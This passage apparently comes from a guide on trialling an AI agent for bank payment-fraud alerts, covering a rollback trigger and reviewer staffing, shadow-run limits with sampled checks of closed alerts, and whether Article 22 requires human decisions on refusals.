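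5. **Keep a way back.** The bank decides in advance what would make it reverse the change. At an 80% catch rate, reviewing is cheaper than blocking once more than 62.5% of the newly blocked payments are genuine, so that is a natural trigger. It also needs people. Those 200 payments are almost three reviewers' daily work, and a bank that has already moved those reviewers elsewhere can't return to the old limit at short notice.

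The background run works well here because people still decide the affected cases. It is less informative when the bank wants the agent to refer more alerts. The agent can count the alerts it now closes that the new limit would send to reviewers, but nobody checks whether it was right to close them. The SOC has to investigate a random sample of these alerts to learn whether the extra reviews would find anything.

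Before the trial starts, the bank also has to settle whether Article 22 requires a person to decide any of the 200 refusals that would move to the agent.
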